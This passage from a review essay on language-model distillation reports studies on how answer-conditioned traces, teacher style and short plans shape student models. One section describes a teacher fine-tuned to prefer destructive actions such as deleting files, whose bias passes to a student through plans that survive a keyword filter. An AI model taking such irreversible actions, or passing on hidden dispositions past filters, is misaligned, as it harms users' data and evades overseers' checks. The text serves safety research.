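Two studies of skill kept the final answers fixed and changed how the traces were written. The first, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one from a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned copies of the same model on each set. Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

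| Training traces | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 95.1% |
| Written without the answer, then shortened to match | 95.0% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Asking for reasoning towards a known answer lowered the student's score by 16.2 points, and the shortened traces rule out length as the cause. Much of the drop came from a small amount of text. Lee and colleagues took the 438 traces that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, and a student trained on only these traces scored 64.2%. When they deleted the single line where each trace first gave the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, a new student scored 88.8%. A student trained on the same problems, with traces written without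 knowing the answer, scored 94.0%, so the deletion recovered 83% of the loss.

The student also acquired a habit of stating the answer early. On MATH-500, where it wasn't shown the answers, 48.7% of its traces stated the answer within the first fifth, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on ordinary traces. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. This habit counts as a disposition, and it appeared on new prompts. The size of the effect depends on the measure, because the student with the habit also wrote longer traces. When Lee and colleagues instead looked for the answer within a fixed number of characters, the gap on comparable problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

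The shorter traces changed the student most. Their median length was about 18,200 characters, against 24,700 for traces written without the answer. Those longer traces came from the student's own model working in its usual way, so the student had little to learn from them.

Accuracy also fell when the student and teacher came from different model families. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from a Llama-based Nemotron model and 10.2 points when trained on traces from a GLM model. However, nobody trained a student on the answers alone, and the student didn't inherit its lower accuracy from the teacher, which could solve the problems. The study shows that the way a trace is written affects the student even when the answer is right. It doesn't show whether an unrelated preference would pass to the student in the same way.

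The second study, *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), comes closer to swapping teachers. One student trained on 5,000 coding examples with traces and answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Another trained on the same questions and answers, but with traces that a Qwen model had written to fit them, in the style of the student's own model family. The second student scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two tests of writing short programs, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for the first. The students scored about the same on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

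Each student was trained only once, and the scores varied widely during training. The student trained on Fable 5's traces reached 66.5% on HumanEval+, fell to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6%, so a final difference of 3.7 points could easily be noise. The lead on MBPP+ held at every checkpoint. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn from, but acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate style from other differences between the traces. The comparison also controlled for the number of examples but not their length.

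Wang tested only accuracy, but the same swap could test whether a disposition transfers. If a biased teacher's answers stayed in place and a neutral model supplied the traces, any drop in transfer would come from losing the teacher's own reasoning. But the neutral model would have to argue for the biased answers, so some of the bias might get into its traces.

### Short plans that carry a bias

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a disposition doesn't need long text to transfer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe jobs, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe", and used the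 rest to train a student with the same base model. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

The biased teacher's plans averaged between 8.9 and 13.9 words, depending on the training run, while the base model's plans for the same prompts averaged 65 to 66. After filtering, a student learned from an average of 145 plans totaling about 1,600 words, which is less text than many single reasoning traces contain.

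The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the effect, because learning to write terse plans makes a student commit to an action sooner. Dang and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of control student. One kind learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. They also tested the students in an environment that let students investigate before acting.

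| Student | Destructive first choice, one turn | Destructive first choice, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Nearly half of the single-turn effect could therefore come from fine-tuning on short plans of any kind. Over several turns, most of that generic effect disappears, but the biased teacher's student is still 20 points more likely than the reversible-action control to start with a destructive action. The control teachers wrote in the same terse form, so the short style does not transmit the bias.

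The filter itself may transmit part of the bias. In the three runs, it removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans, but at most 3 of 400 for either control, and left plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 different prompts. Which prompts are missing depends on the teacher's bias, so a dataset of harmless plans can still contain information about what the filter removed. With larger Qwen models as teacher and student, the filter kept most of the data and the bias still passed on, to 33.1% against 3.8% at 14 billion parameters. Heavy filtering therefore isn't necessary for the effect.

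The visible actions don't explain how the student picked up the bias either. The biased teacher's remaining plans used less consequential tools than the plans of the control with reversible actions, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the bias.

The amount of text predicts transfer poorly here. The three students chose destructive actions first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. If the study lists its runs in the same order throughout, the first student trained on only 64 plans and the second on 245. This doesn't mean that less data causes more transfer, because the filter probably removes more plans from a more strongly biased teacher, which also has more bias to pass on. With only three runs and such a wide spread, the average is also uncertain.

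This study measures a disposition on new prompts, but it has no separate traces and answers. It also didn't train a student on long plans from an equally biased teacher, so it can't show whether longer plans would have transmitted more. It does show that about 1,600 words can be enough to transmit the disposition. Kim and Choi got transfer using only the biased model's scores, with none of its text, and the transfer disappeared when they removed just the difference between the biased and unbiased judges' scores.

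### Which sentences come from the teacher

A long trace exposes a student to thousands of the teacher's tokens, but many of them may be tokens that the student would have written anyway. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked at this from the student's side. They took three models that had already trained on reasoning traces, had them answer new mathematics and science questions, and split the responses into sentences. For each sentence they computed a probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, always with the same preceding text. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they used the geometric mean:

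$$p=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

A shared sentence has about the same probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, so the student could have written it before distillation. A teacher sentence is much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, and a student sentence is the reverse. A boosted sentence has similar probabilities under the teacher and the original student, but a clearly different probability, usually higher, under the distilled student.

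Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the responses on average, so distillation had affected most of what the students wrote. But the original student already gave boosted sentences about the same probability as the teacher did. Training made them more common without adding anything specific to the teacher.

Teacher sentences were most frequent near the beginning, where the models analysed the question and planned their approach. Liu, Yan and colleagues suggest that such early planning is characteristic of the teachers. They also note that the original students could not properly produce the marker that opens a block of thinking. The method may add to the pattern too. Once a response has started in the teacher's manner, the original student can continue it from the preceding text, so later sentences look less distinctive.

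If the teacher's traces follow the same pattern, their first few hundred tokens may reveal more about the teacher than the next few thousand. This is only a reasonable guess, because Liu, Yan and colleagues measured the students' outputs, not the teacher's. Their categories also cover every difference between teacher and student, and most of those differences are presumably in skill and style rather than dispositions.

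Some evidence suggests that differences in how teachers reason persist in their students. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* trained Qwen3-8B on traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 tends to jump from one new idea to another. On new competition problems, the student trained on its traces had a 12% higher probability of doing the same than the student trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces. A student trained only on one-number answers would be very unlikely to learn this habit.

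### What a final response gives away

After its hidden reasoning, a model often writes out a whole solution rather than just a number, choosing its own method, notation and emphasis. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, found that these responses contain signs of how the teacher reasons. They trained a model to write a reasoning trace from only a question and a final response. Its traces resembled a teacher's real trace more when it was given that teacher's response than when it was given another teacher's. A judge model picked the trace based on the teacher's own response in 57% to 65% of comparisons across four model families, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. For a fifth family, which the model had not trained on, the figure was 61%.

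Shen and colleagues made these comparisons only where the two responses reached the same final answer, so the signal had to come from the way the teachers wrote their responses. The signal is modest and concerns style of reasoning, which may have little to do with a teacher's preferences or biases. Still, it means that even after the traces are deleted, a student can learn something about how its teacher works from the written solutions that remain. The comparison between a 3,000-token trace and a five-token answer leaves that out.
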